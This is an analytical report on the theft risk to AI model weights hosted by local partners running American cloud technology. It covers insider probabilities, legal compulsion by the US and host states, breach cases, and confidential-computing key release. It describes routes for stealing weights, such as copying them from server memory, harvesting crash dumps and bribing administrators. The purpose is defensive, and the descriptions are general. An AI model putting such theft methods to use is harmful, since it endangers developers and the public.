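Multiplying V by P is correct only if the two companies fail independently, and a determined thief would try to prevent that. Someone who has already recruited a vendor engineer has a good reason to spend the rest of the budget on the partner. If the partner's chance of failing is 50 per cent, not 13.9 per cent, in years when the vendor fails, the risk under two-party control rises from 2.5 to 9.1 per cent. Under independent access it falls from 29.5 to 23.0 per cent, because more of the failures happen in the same years.

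If the failures overlap as much as possible, the risk is 13.9 per cent under two-party control and 18.1 per cent under independent access. The overlap can remove most of the advantage of two-party control, but it cannot make the risk higher than with the vendor alone.

The two insiders don't need to know about each other. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who they work for and invent a cause that suits each target. A vendor engineer might believe they are helping a journalist, while a partner administrator thinks they are being paid to test a new product.

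The two companies can also be compromised together because they share technology. *Schneider on Security* notes that replicated servers tend to fail separately by accident, but an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. In a partner-operated cloud, the partner runs the vendor's code, so a flaw in the login software could let an outsider pass as staff of both companies without recruiting an insider at either.

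RAND applies a stricter test to protections meant to back each other up. It asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and it counts a layer only if that layer is expected to hold when all the others have completely failed. An approval step that runs on the vendor's identity system would not count as a layer against a hostile vendor. S3NS's update quarantine comes closer to qualifying because it does not depend on the systems it inspects.

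People can also become less careful because they know that someone else is checking. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* examined calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after 11 September 2001, and argued that more guards might make the sites less secure. He proposed three mechanisms. In common-mode error, the added safeguard causes others to fail, for instance because a new guard is working for the attacker. In social shirking, each guard relies on the rest. In overcompensation, managers take more risks because they feel safer.

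Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error could make the system less secure as guards were added, and shirking worsened that effect, but overcompensation did not produce it. These results come from a model, not records of real sites. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied to Sagan that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to use, and that extra guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

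Shirking seems the most likely of these problems in a partner-operated cloud. S3NS has so many updates to check that it could come to rely on Google's own testing, while Google's engineers could become less careful because S3NS inspects everything. Neither would then be checking the updates properly.

### Staff counts, paths and time

The example treats each employee as one possible route to the weights. But an administrator who can log in remotely and enter the server room has two routes, while a receptionist has none. RAND notes that different kinds of attack can act as independent routes, so a strong defence against one does not make up for a gap in another. An outsider could also steal an administrator's password without any employee's cooperation. A developer would learn more from listing each route to the weights, and who else must act before it works, than from counting staff.

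The rate is unlikely to be 0.1 per cent at both companies, or to stay constant as more people need access. Stanford News (2017) reported in an interview that 5.1 million people held American security clearances in 2014, and that vetting often becomes less reliable as more people need clearances. If the partner's employees were twice as likely to turn as the vendor's, P would be 25.9 per cent. The risk would be 39.4 per cent under independent access and 4.7 per cent under two-party control.

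An employee who turns may stay in the job, which raises the risk under two-party control. If both companies must fail in the same year, the risk over five years is 12.0 per cent. But if an employee who turns in the first year can wait for someone at the other company to turn in the fourth, it is 33.4 per cent.

As a partial remedy, Shamir's scheme lets the owner of a secret issue new pieces that don't combine with the old ones, without changing the secret. A thief who stole one company's piece last year would then have to start again. An employee who still works there could copy the new piece, so companies would also need to move people between roles or check them again.

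### When the partner takes someone else's place

Comparing the partner-run cloud with "the vendor alone" makes the American operator look safer than it is, because a US-run site abroad also employs local technicians, guards and contractors, and may rent its building. RAND's SL3 measures require the guards to come from the organisation itself or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, which implies that a landlord's staff are a risk too.

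Suppose the US-run site has the same 200 vendor employees and 50 local workers, and each of the 250 could reach the weights alone. The risk is then 22.1 per cent. If a partner's 150 employees replace the local workers and the vendor keeps all 200 of its own people on the system, 350 people have independent access and the risk rises to 29.5 per cent. If the vendor instead withdraws everyone except 50 engineers, 200 people remain, and the risk falls to 18.1 per cent even under independent access and to 0.7 per cent under two-party control.

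The host state can also pressure local workers at an American site. If it can direct the 50 local workers in this example, that site is certain to fail, just as a partner-run site is under independent access. Under two-party control, the partner-run site with 50 vendor engineers has only those engineers' own 4.9 per cent risk of failure, or 23.9 per cent if the partner's staff have a 20 per cent chance of defeating the hardware.

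## Does a local operator keep the vendor's government out, and what can the host state compel?

Giving only the local operator the administrator accounts and master keys reassures a ministry that wants to keep the American vendor away from its files, but it worries an AI developer that doesn't want the operator to have access to its model weights.

The same division affects which company a court would order to provide access. When a vendor gives up its own access, its home government loses one way to reach the weights, and the partner becomes the most useful company to order.

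### What an American order can reach

The main American rule came out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. US prosecutors had a warrant for them under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when service providers must give customers' data to the authorities. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, 2020) recounts Microsoft's argument that it was only a caretaker of the emails, and that a court can make a bank produce its own records from a foreign branch but not the contents of a customer's safe-deposit box there. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, but at least five federal courts elsewhere sided with the government.

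Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could rule. A provider under US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Congress did not define those words, and Hemmings and colleagues expect courts to interpret them using the rules on subpoenas.

A legal opinion from the University of Cologne finds that American courts apply those rules differently. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to the data, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to get it. In 1959, an appeals court found that a bank controlled a branch's records if any of its officers could have them sent to head office for a business purpose. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* describes the practical test as the usual one and says it covers technical access and "operational leverage" over an affiliate.

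On either reading, the CLOUD Act reaches a European company with an American parent, even if its staff and data centres are local. In *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, a memo that the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote for the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022) conclude that the parent controls its subsidiary's data.

The French Senate's inquiry into public procurement called Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, to a hearing on 10 June 2025 (*Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He conceded that he could not, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's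 *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". The admission concerned data that Microsoft itself hosts, so it does not settle whether US authorities could obtain data hosted by Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software but belongs to Capgemini and Orange.

### When a European firm runs American technology

No court is known to have applied the CLOUD Act to a partner-operated cloud. Skadden (2019), an American law firm, discussed a related example in which a German business stores data with a German provider that backs up to a US provider's infrastructure. Skadden thought it uncertain whether the US provider would control that data. A vendor that only licenses its software has a better argument than that US provider that it does not control the data, because it does not run the machines.

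US authorities could also serve an order on the partner. Ramos and colleagues describe two ways for a European company to stay wholly outside the Act. The first is to have no corporate tie to any company with a US presence and to do too little business in the United States for an American court to claim jurisdiction. The second applies if the company has such a tie, and requires that the American company not possess or control the data. S3NS probably can't use the first way because its majority owner, Thales, has American subsidiaries. It would have to show that neither those subsidiaries nor Google has control over data in the French cloud. Bleu is in much the same position because Capgemini and Orange also do business in the United States.

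The Cologne opinion is somewhat more reassuring on this point. It cites a 2014 Supreme Court decision in favour of Daimler for the view that a US subsidiary is not enough to expose its European parent to American lawsuits of every kind. A suit limited to the company's dealings with Americans requires much less. Both opinions discuss a 2018 case in which an appeals court allowed such a suit against a German software company, though it called the decision close. The company had no US office, took payment only in euros and wrote its contracts under German law, but over three years it earned just under $200,000 from 156 American customers. A cloud that sells only to French public bodies is much less exposed to such a suit, but accepting American customers would increase the risk.

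Encryption strengthens the vendor's defence. Ramos and colleagues point out that the Act does not oblige providers to be able to decrypt what they store. A provider without the keys cannot tell whether it holds the data named in a warrant, so prosecutors would struggle to prove control. The Cologne authors agree that the Act would probably not require a vendor that has cut off its own access to data to disclose it. But they warn that American procedure requires companies to preserve evidence they expect a court to need, and that a vendor that deliberately made itself unable to comply could risk fines or criminal penalties. They cite no case in which a court punished a cloud company for this.

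The vendor still writes the updates, and a court that looks at practical ability might ask whether the vendor could write one that copies data. Neither opinion addresses this. In 2016 an American magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI open a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether such an order was lawful. S3NS's inspection of updates would be a further obstacle to such an order against Google.

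An American who works for the partner gives US authorities a simpler route to the data. Ramos and colleagues say that if US authorities have no jurisdiction over a European company, they cannot lawfully use the CLOUD Act to get its data through such an employee, but that in practice they most likely could. A US court can subpoena an American living abroad, fine them up to $100,000 for refusing and seize their property in the United States. The employee may be ordered not to tell their employer, and one who doesn't know their rights might download the files and hand them over. The memo therefore advises against giving US nationals access to relevant data.

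The Dutch NCSC itself thought the US government was unlikely to use the CLOUD Act often to reach European data. Its staff said in *'Small chance' of U.S. government accessing European data under CLOUD Act* that they had studied the Act because it was well documented, not because they thought it a large threat. A follow-up memo, *Number of CLOUD Act requests* (Jongen, Ramos and van Wengen, 2022), suggested encryption and ringfencing to anyone still worried.

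These estimates cover police requests, and intelligence collection follows other rules. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies can require providers to hand over foreigners' communications without an individual warrant. After a secret court blocked one such order to a data centre, Congress in 2024 widened the definition of a provider to include almost any service company with access to equipment that stores or carries communications. For servers abroad, in the Cologne paper's view, the outcome again depends on whether an American company controls the server. The paper says the section would lapse on 20 April 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Under a presidential order from 1981, the National Security Agency can also collect data abroad by exploiting flaws in equipment, without asking the operator. A local operator offers no legal protection against that,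 only whatever technical security it has.

### Why this protects weights less than files

This legal protection does little for an American developer's weights. The developer keeps its own copy in the United States, where US authorities can order it to hand that copy over without having to argue about who controls a server in France. CLOUD Act warrants are also poorly suited to obtaining a model. Prosecutors must show probable cause that the data will be evidence of a crime, and the Act covers only communications, files that customers store in the cloud, and related records. If Google ran its own model on S3NS, the weights would probably be Google's own business data, which the Act does not cover.

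A partner-run cloud can close one way for US authorities to get a ministry's questions to an American developer's model, but it doesn't affect whether they can get the model itself. The choice of operator would matter more to a European developer. If a French company stored its weights on a US-run cloud, US authorities could order the provider to hand them over, and using a French operator might avoid that.

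### SecNumCloud's claim to immunity

In 2022 ANSSI added detailed rules to the SecNumCloud scheme to protect against foreign law. The provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment must be in the EU. Any one company from outside the EU may hold, directly or indirectly, at most 24 per cent of the provider's shares or votes, and all such companies together at most 39 per cent. These companies may not have a veto or the power to appoint most of the board. The provider must administer and monitor the service from inside the EU.

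The ownership limits are meant to prevent the clear case, in which the provider has an American parent. A separate rule requires that suppliers such as Google have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. It also covers technical data that contains information about customers, including administrators' identities, infrastructure logs and access settings. The rule is close to the practical-ability test that some American courts use, so a provider that complies has good evidence against a claim that Google controls the data. But none of the rules on foreign law restricts employees' nationality, which leaves open the route through American staff that Ramos and colleagues describe.

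The claim of immunity is therefore reasonable for orders to the vendor, though no American court has tested it. But such immunity would not make the partner independent of its supplier. The US government could, without asking for any data, use export controls to forbid Google to send updates, and S3NS would then have to maintain its cloud alone. A French government reply published by the National Assembly describes partner clouds as a way to "contain" dependence on non-European technology, which is a more modest aim than ending it.

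ANSSI requires the provider to be able to keep the service running if it loses a supplier, using its own skills or services available from at least two other companies. S3NS could realistically keep an existing version running for some time, but finding and fixing new flaws in Google's software for years would be much harder.

These customer protections make it harder for a model developer that acts as a supplier to find out who has accessed its weights. An American developer would want the infrastructure logs and access settings, but ANSSI's rule bars non-EU suppliers from obtaining them if they contain information about customers. The provider must also promise not to tell third parties anything about the service without the customer's written permission. S3NS could probably send logs with the customer information removed, but the developer would then rely on S3NS to decide what to remove.

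The continuity rule could cause a deeper conflict. Two-party control requires the developer to have a veto, which it gets by keeping a decryption key. On a strict reading of the rule, ANSSI could object that this veto lets a supplier stop the service. S3NS might answer that it could switch to another company's model, since the rule allows a choice between two suppliers. ANSSI's December 2025 decision did not cover managed AI services, so it gives no guidance on this. If ANSSI took the strict view, S3NS would have to hold both the weights and the keys.

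In another reply published by the French National Assembly, the French government hoped that planned EU laws on cybersecurity, cloud and AI would produce a common European scheme for protection against foreign law. Such a scheme would extend the protection of customers' data to Germany and other countries, and might extend the conflict over weights too.

### What the host state can demand

The host state has clear jurisdiction because the operator, its staff and the building are all on its territory. The American test of control is not unusual either. Hogan Lovells' *Demystifying the US CLOUD Act* (2019) found it apparently consistent with the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, which requires member states to be able to order anyone on their soil to produce data in their possession or control. A partner with exclusive control of its cloud plainly has such control over the data. The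 more completely S3NS shuts Google out, the harder it is for S3NS to tell a French judge that it cannot comply.

French prosecutors can search a company's premises and require it to hand over information relevant to an investigation. Under article 434-15-2 of the criminal code, a person who refuses to give up a decryption key risks three years in prison and a fine of €270,000. The penalty applies only if someone may have used the encryption to prepare or commit a crime, which would rarely be true of the encryption on a model's weights.

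French intelligence law is a more plausible route. Article L871-1 of the internal security code requires companies that provide encryption services to give authorised agents the means of decrypting data within 72 hours, unless they can show that they are unable to. The code also lets the intelligence services use their surveillance powers to protect France's major economic, industrial and scientific interests, and an official could argue that these include a leading AI model. But Parliament wrote these powers for watching people and reading communications, the prime minister must authorise each use, and no public decision shows whether they extend to copying a company's software.

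The French cabinet can also requisition people, goods and services under the defence code when activities essential to the life of the nation are under threat. A decree could probably force S3NS to keep a model running. No one has tested whether it could force S3NS to copy the weights for the state.

In Germany, prosecutors can seize objects and data that may serve as evidence, and a court can detain a third party for up to six months for refusing to hand them over. German law provides less legal basis than French law for taking a model for economic reasons. The act governing the BND, the foreign intelligence service, forbids it to use its foreign telecommunications surveillance to gain competitive advantages. That ban covers only one kind of collection by one agency, so it does not rule out other ways of gaining access to Delos.

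EU law adds to both countries' powers. Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one member state has been able to send an order for electronic evidence directly to a service provider in another. The European Commission can also request access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, to evaluate it under article 92 of the AI Act. This power is the most clearly aimed at models, but it applies to the developer, not the cloud operator, and an evaluator could usually work through an interface without receiving the weights. Trade secret protection would not block an order under any of these powers, because the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets does not limit authorities' lawful demands for information.

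Emirati prosecutors can search premises and seize evidence too, but a developer would have more reason to look at who owns and runs the operator. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs G42, is also the country's national security adviser. The state may not need a formal order to make a request of a company he chairs, and an informal request would leave no court record. The UAE's 2021 data protection law would not help a developer, since it covers personal data and exempts government and security bodies. Outsiders also have far fewer published rules and court decisions for judging the limits of the security services' powers.

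No government is publicly known to have used legal powers to take a model's weights from a cloud operator. That is only weak evidence that it will not happen, since intelligence orders are normally secret and few closed models have run on other companies' machines abroad. A French dispute with X, the American social media company, is a fairly similar case. X said in July 2025 that French authorities had asked for access to its recommendation algorithm as part of a criminal investigation, and that it had refused. X could refuse because it held the algorithm itself. If a French company had been running it, the authorities could have turned to that company, whose managers live in France and have much more to lose there.

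### Counting the legal systems

The table assumes an American developer, an American vendor and a site in one foreign country. It counts each state that could order someone to hand over the hosted weights or the developer's own copy.

| | US firm operates | Host-country firm operates | Local partner operates US technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the US can order | Developer and operator | Developer | Developer and vendor |
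| Whom the host state can order | Operator's local subsidiary and staff | Operator, its local owners and all its staff | Partner, its local owners and all its staff |
| Who could resist from outside the host state | Operator's head office | Developer, if it holds a key | Developer or vendor, if either holds a key |
| Legal systems | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The number of governments is the same in every column, so adding a partner does not by itself add a government. It does give the host state control over more of the operating company. At a US-run site, French police could order a local technician to cooperate, but engineers in the United States could suspend that technician's account as soon as they noticed. At a partner-run site, the senior managers, security team and most privileged administrators are all subject to the host state, so nobody abroad can override the order unless the developer or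 vendor has kept a key.

More governments can issue orders when the companies come from different countries. If a French developer put its weights in an Emirati cloud built on Microsoft's technology, France could issue orders to the developer, the UAE to the operator and the United States to the vendor. In France and Germany, EU law also gives powers to the Commission and to prosecutors from other member states, whichever firm runs the site.

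## How much risk do the partner's staff and contracts add?

The host state can order a partner's employee to copy weights, and a thief can bribe, threaten or deceive the same employee. The damage the employee could do depends on their job. The table is for a cloud that uses no confidential computing or other hardware protection.

| Role at the partner | What the person could reach | What might stop them |
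|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The decrypted weights, and often the keys | Approval rules, logs, limits on outgoing data |
| Support engineer | Whatever the repair session or its diagnostic files expose | A competent supervisor, a time limit |
| Hardware technician | Ports and maintenance connections on running machines | An escort, cameras, sealed cases |
| Guard | The room, but no login | Entry logs, a second guard |
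| Subcontractor | Anything from a guard's access (a cleaner) to nearly an administrator's (a firm that maintains monitoring software) | The partner's own checks on its suppliers |

Administrators add the most risk. An administrator of the machine that serves a model can pause the serving program and copy the decrypted weights from its memory, or start a second copy of the program that writes the weights to a file. If the model runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer on shared hardware), whoever controls the underlying software can do the same without an account on the virtual machine.

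Support engineers could come across weights by accident. When a program crashes, it often leaves a crash dump, a copy of its memory that engineers use to find the fault. A dump from a model server could contain part of the weights, and an engineer might attach it to a routine message to the vendor.

A technician gains little by carrying parts away, because a disk is useless without its key and an accelerator's memory empties soon after the power goes off. Connecting a device to a running machine is a more promising attack. RAND notes that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a computer, and a guard could plug one in as easily as a technician. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, said he had seen no reports of anyone using such a cable in an attack, though he assumed that somebody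 was buying them.

### More people to recruit and more copies to guard

RAND lists five ways of attacking through people. Two target whole organisations, through leverage over a company or access that its leaders approve. The other three target individuals, through bribery, extortion or "candidate placement", in which the attacker gets their own person hired. A partner adds a second workforce that a thief can target in these ways, and a new partner that has to hire quickly may be easier to infiltrate.

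It is hard to say how likely such attacks are to succeed. RAND's specialists largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very varied answers about human intelligence, physical access and suppliers, where a partner adds the most risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found less doubt about threats to the know-how behind training. Its participants rated threats through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. That rating probably overstates the risk to the weights themselves, because nobody can pass on terabytes of weights in a conversation as they can know-how. It is a better guide to the risk to passwords and keys.

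Nevo was far more pessimistic than the earlier worked example, which used 0.1 per cent a year. He doubted that the head of any leading AI company has 50 employees who could each be trusted, with 98 per cent confidence, not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, he said, the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds. Trust is harder still for the developer of a hosted model, which did not choose the partner's staff and may never learn their names.

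Besides limiting who has access, RAND advises keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. It calls this a prerequisite for many other controls and lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a route of attack. Hosting a model with a partner works against this advice by creating at least one more copy. It probably creates several, because a service that must stay available usually runs on many machines and in more than one building.

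### Supervisors who could not follow the work

In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department allowed only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle the data involved, which included material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft worked around this rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who were usually employed by a subcontractor. An engineer in China met an escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government system.

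One subcontractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if an innocently named script did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". Microsoft replied that its overseas staff had no direct access to customer data, that escorts received training, and that an internal review process checked requests. ProPublica wrote that it was hard to know whether any escorted engineer had attacked the government, so the case is evidence of weak supervision but not of theft.

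The weakness carries over almost directly to model weights, because France's SecNumCloud rules also rely on supervised sessions, and a supervisor has to understand a command to know whether to forbid it. A request to run a diagnostic tool could hide an instruction to copy the serving program's memory. S3NS's supervisors are likely to do better than the escorts because S3NS runs the platform every day, but Google's engineers wrote it and will usually know more. This supervision guards against the vendor but not against the partner's own administrators.

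After the story, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that no foreign engineer should ever have access to the department's systems, but ProPublica later reported that the department had left open the possibility of using escorted engineers abroad. The department's September 2025 rules bar staff from adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they give access to. According to ProPublica, providers must also log who escorted whom, each person's country of origin, the commands run and the settings changed. A model developer could ask a partner to follow the same rules.

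### Support agents who sold what they could see

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents for customers' records. Weiss and Roberts (2025, *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*) traced part of the theft to an Indian service centre run by TaskUs, an outsourcing company based in Texas. The agents needed to see customers' accounts to do their jobs and, according to one source, earned $500 to $700 a month. The breach affected 69,461 people (Paganini, 2025, *Coinbase data breach impacted 69,461 individuals*), and Coinbase estimated that it would cost $180 million to $400 million.

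*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) summarises a customers' lawsuit against TaskUs that gives the fullest account of the method. The customers allege that one employee began stealing records in September 2024, sometimes photographed 200 accounts in a day, and recruited colleagues, including team leaders and managers. The buyers allegedly paid $200 a picture, so 200 pictures would have brought in $40,000, or about five to seven years' wages. TaskUs says that the allegations are without merit and that it found only two employees who stole data, though it laid off 226 people at the centre in January 2025.

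A single photograph of a screen could capture a typical decryption key, which is only 64 characters long when written out. A leading model is too large to steal this way. Partners can prevent keys from being photographed by keeping them in hardware that never displays them.

The economics of the Coinbase bribery carry over to model weights more easily. Weiss and Roberts reported that the criminals were probably a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties, which suggests that a bribery campaign doesn't require an intelligence service. They also approached other outsourcing companies that worked for Coinbase, and some of those attempts succeeded. A thief who wanted a model could likewise try the developer, the vendor and the partner in turn. An administrator presumably earns far more than a call-centre agent and would need a larger bribe, but the weights are also worth far more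 than a customer's record.

Neither Microsoft's escorts nor the TaskUs agents worked for an operating partner. The French partners have had little time to build a track record, and it will be an incomplete guide anyway because SecNumCloud's confidentiality rule limits what they can tell outsiders.

### Whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders

A developer's own security commitments might not cover the partner's staff. Anthropic, which serves its Claude models partly through other companies' clouds, became involved in a public argument about this. In May 2025 it changed a footnote in its voluntary safety policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security safeguards must withstand. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

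The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one with persistent access, or the ability to request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. It still promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that these two statements conflicted. He reasoned that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers make them, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic. He concluded that Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams at those companies and probably could not. He read "insiders" as Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors.

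Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere the company deployed its models, including clouds. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee said that Habryka's scenario was out of scope, and cited a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, to support counting outside staff with access as insiders. The employee also doubted that a cloud company would try such a theft, but agreed to press for clearer wording in the next version. Habryka also thought a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

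The main disagreement was about what counts as access. Habryka estimated that the definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. The employee replied that it covered fewer people outside Anthropic than inside, because few people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to the systems, and the employee could not explain why. In a partner-run cloud, an administrator may be technically able to copy the weights without being authorised to access them.

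RAND's categories fit Habryka's reading somewhat better. RAND gives company employees as its example of an insider threat and lists "vendors with access to information" separately, under supply chain attacks. This is evidence only of how the terms are used, since RAND was not interpreting Anthropic's policy.

The policy has since changed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its industry recommendations go further. Developers of models that could automate AI research should be able to show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and should have security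 roughly equal to RAND's SL4.

"Other insiders" may or may not include a partner's administrators. If they count as sophisticated insiders, the ASL-3 standard as amended in 2025 gave no assurance about them. Otherwise, Anthropic has to treat them as outside attackers who run the machines, and would struggle to stop them without hardware protection.

### Duties along a chain of contracts

When a US firm runs the site, the developer either employs the staff there or deals directly with the company that does. A partner-run cloud involves at least a licence between the vendor and the partner and a service contract between the partner and the customer. The developer may have a contract only with the vendor, in which case the partner would owe the developer nothing directly, even if a partner employee stole the weights.

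The partner would then have to tell the vendor about a theft, and the vendor would have to tell the developer. If each contract allowed 72 hours for notice, the developer might not find out for six days. In that time, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a two-terabyte model more than 30 times. Fast notice prevents a theft only if the cloud also limits outgoing data so strictly that copying takes weeks. Even after a theft, fast notice would let the developer change the keys that protect other copies and warn governments.

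Breach reports can be delayed at any point in the chain. TaskUs says it told Coinbase about the stolen records immediately. According to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delayed revealing data breach that may cost up to $400M*, which cited Reuters, Coinbase knew as early as January 2025 but told regulators and users only on 14 May. European data protection law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data to regulators, but model weights are not normally personal data. The developer would need its own deadline in writing, and an exception to any confidentiality promise the partner had made to its customers.

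A right to audit is only useful if it covers what actually happens in the cloud. Microsoft said it had told the American government about its escorts, but a security plan it gave the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention work in China or foreign engineers. Government reviewers and an outside auditor were supposed to examine such documents. A developer would learn more from the current list of accounts, the subcontractors' names and the session logs than from a written plan.

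The model developer is also in a weaker position than the Pentagon, because it is often the partner's supplier, not its customer. If only the vendor may inspect the partner, the developer has to rely on a company that wants the cloud to succeed. In France, ANSSI's limits on what non-EU suppliers may see could also prevent the developer from seeing some of the logs.

RAND's SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the organisation's own, so a developer would want the partner to vet its administrators to the developer's standard. But a partner will usually follow the host state's vetting rules, which check whether people are a danger to that state. An administrator could pass this vetting and still be willing to copy an American model for their own government. The escorts' clearances also did not measure their skill.

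Coinbase said it was reimbursing customers whom the criminals had defrauded, while other customers sued TaskUs. A stolen model could cost its developer far more than a partner the size of S3NS could pay, unless its parent company guaranteed the debt. Compensation would not bring the weights back, and people harmed by a thief's use of the model would have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

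### What a partner can contribute

However, a partner's staff may replace a larger and less visible group. Microsoft's engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere also worked on the Defense Department's cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated the arrangement, said officials had suggested hiring Americans to maintain it directly, but he rejected the idea as too expensive. ProPublica reported that Microsoft did not respond to questions about his account. A partner-run cloud does roughly what those officials wanted, because a local team operates it. If S3NS's staff in France take over access that a vendor's worldwide workforce would otherwise have, fewer people may be able to steal the weights.

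A partner can also keep its own records. Erickson said that an escort does not stop an engineer from doing harm but does provide "a recording and a witness". In the Pentagon's cloud, Microsoft and its subcontractors supplied both. If a separate company holds the logs, a dishonest vendor engineer would need help from someone there to erase them.

G42, Core42's parent, makes similar claims about its own controls. It says that American chips in its data centres run in an environment with screened staff, strict authorisation, continuous logging and segregated systems, and that the American and Emirati governments guided the environment's design. G42 also plans to track cryptographically how customers use the computing power, to show that the chips stay where American export rules allow. Such tracking might reveal a stolen model running on G42's own machines, but not one copied to machines elsewhere.

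The partner's strongest motive for vigilance is that its business depends on keeping the vendor out. An attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network software, shows why customers benefit when someone checks a supplier's updates. As Nevo recounted to Rodriguez and Harris, attackers believed to be working for Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in the company's updates from 2019. It reached 18,000 organisations, and the attackers used it against more than 200 of them and had undetected access for about 14 months. A partner that tested each update in isolation might have noticed the backdoor. But the malicious program waited about two weeks before contacting its controllers, so a shorter test could have missed it.

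A partner has less reason to scrutinize its own administrators closely, and it controls the logs that record their actions. Those logs would protect the weights only if the developer or vendor had a live copy that the partner's staff could not change.

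## Can a partner run the machines without being able to read the weights?

Confidential computing is meant to stop the partner's administrators from copying a model out of a server's memory. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never receives, so an administrator can start or stop the machine but cannot read its memory. This is a strong defence against software access, but it is much weaker against people who can also open the server, as the partner's staff can.

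The most detailed public plan for using it this way comes from NVIDIA, whose accelerators run many leading models. In 2026, NVIDIA published a design for placing closed models on machines the developer does not run, and it promises that the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights and source code".

### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the order of events, which in a partner-run cloud would be roughly as follows.

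1. The developer builds and signs a software image, which contains everything the virtual machine will run. It encrypts the weights and writes a release policy stating which software and hardware may receive the decryption key. The encrypted weights go to the partner's storage, and the key and policy go to a key-release service.
2. The partner configures the server, switches the accelerators to their confidential mode and starts the developer's image as a protected virtual machine.
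3. The processor measures the image by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. A verifier sends a random number. The protected machine returns signed evidence from the processor and the accelerators, covering their firmware, their settings and the hash. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unexpected firmware, unapproved software and accelerators with protection switched off.
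6. The key-release service sends the key to the protected machine over a secure channel.
7. The protected machine decrypts the weights and starts answering users.

The key in step 6 crosses the partner's network, so the service has to encrypt it for one recipient. In a similar design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected machine creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its signed evidence. The service encrypts the model's key with that public key, so only that machine can decrypt it.

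The weights then travel to the accelerators over an encrypted link, but they are probably stored in plain text in the accelerators' own memory. *CloakLM* reports that the hardware controls which programs can read that memory but leaves the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights as encrypted there. Either way, an administrator can't read them. The difference would matter if someone could attach a probe to the memory, which is difficult because it sits in the same package as the chip.

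External key management, in which the developer keeps the key on its own servers, protects the copies of the weights on disk and lets the developer block the next startup by withholding the key. It doesn't remove the need for a protected machine, because the key still has to reach the partner's server, where an administrator could otherwise read the key and the weights as soon as they arrived.

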